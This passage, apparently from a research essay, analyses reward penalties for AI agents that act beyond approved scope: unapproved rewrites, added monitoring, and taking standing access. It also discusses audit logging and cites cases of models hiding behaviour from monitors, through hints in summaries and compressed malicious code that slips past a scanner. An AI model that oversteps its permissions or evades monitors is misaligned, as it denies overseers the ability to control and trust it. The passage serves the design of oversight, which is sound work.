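The ranking flips at c = 0.4, where the penalty on B's 5 scope points equals its lead of 2. Small differences around this value matter in training. If the agent initially chooses B over A 20 percent of the time and β is 0.25, training raises that to 65 percent with a penalty of 0.3 per point and lowers it to 3 percent with a penalty of 0.5 per point.

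But an agent could also make the rewrite and leave out the access and monitoring. With c = 0.5, that response would score 5.5 and beat A. Comparing two particular responses is therefore not enough. Under Shen's condition, the charge has to make the best compliant response better than the best response of any other kind.

| Unapproved action | Extra credit compared with suggesting it | Scope points | Charge above which suggesting is better |
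|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the second job | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Setting up monitoring | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Taking standing access | 0 | 2 | 0 |

A penalty slightly above 1 would therefore make suggesting better than acting in all three cases, but it would also punish harmless mistakes about scope quite heavily.

If evaluators gave full credit for suggestions, the penalty could be much smaller. Response A would then score 6, and an agent that suggested both the rewrite and the monitoring would score 7, the same as B before any penalty. Any penalty above zero would make suggesting the work score higher than doing it without approval. If the employee accepted a suggestion, the agent could do the work with no scope points.

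Full credit might encourage agents to produce long lists of ideas. The form could give credit only for suggestions the employee accepts and subtract 0.1 for each one rejected. If an agent made 20 suggestions and the employee accepted one worth 2 and rejected the rest, the agent would gain only 0.1.

### Questions, hidden access and willing users

Questions in the middle of a task can delay the work, unlike suggestions at the end. An agent penalized for unapproved actions might ask about everything, including whether it may run the repaired report once. A small deduction for asking about actions the request already permitted would discourage this, provided ambiguous requests are exempt, as in OpenAI's test.

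The agent might also never learn to ask. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), none of the trained models learned to ask when it was unclear which contact the user meant. The paper cites earlier work in which agents had to learn to ask from examples of good questions. Developers may therefore need to demonstrate asking before credit for it can have any effect. For the same reason, Li and Shi began their training with a few examples of compliant behavior.

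The form also depends on records of what the agent did, because a penalty based on the agent's final message would reward it for leaving things out. Qu and colleagues require a test to log every channel through which an agent could act outside its scope, since the verdict won't account for anything missing from the log. Tu and Tu check each action before it runs, then compare files, processes and service records afterwards. In the sales-report example, the administrator would need at least a list of the agent's permissions and scheduled tasks before and after the repair.

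No records catch everything, so penalties could still make expansion less visible, as warned earlier. Farquhar and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that learns to compress malicious code so that a scanner does not recognize it. In their loan experiment, the ordinarily trained model avoided the monitor's penalty for explicit mentions of nationality by conveying it through hints in its summaries. The penalty was probably not the main cause of the hints, because the model still used them when the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded explicit mentions. Penalties could still lead other agents to hide their behavior.

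Developers could reduce the incentive to hide unapproved actions by penalizing them more heavily when the agent fails to report them. If developers can find half of the hidden actions in records, the penalty for a discovered one must be more than twice the penalty for a reported one. Otherwise, the average penalty for hiding an action is no higher than the penalty for reporting it. Developers could also keep some checks out of training and use them only for audits, so that training never teaches the agent to evade them.

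Users who want more initiative can authorize it. If the employee writes "fix anything else you find", the rewrite gets no scope points and B's total falls from 5 to 4. Shen's results suggest that an agent trained with a scope penalty can still use wider permission.

The form does not catch standing access that an employee with the authority to grant it has also permitted, because that access gets no scope points. Tu and Tu's charge could still count it as excess because the charge depends on what the task needs, not on what the user allows. Developers would have to decide whether to override the user's permission in such cases. A company might reasonably want them to do so for customer records but not for a scratch directory.
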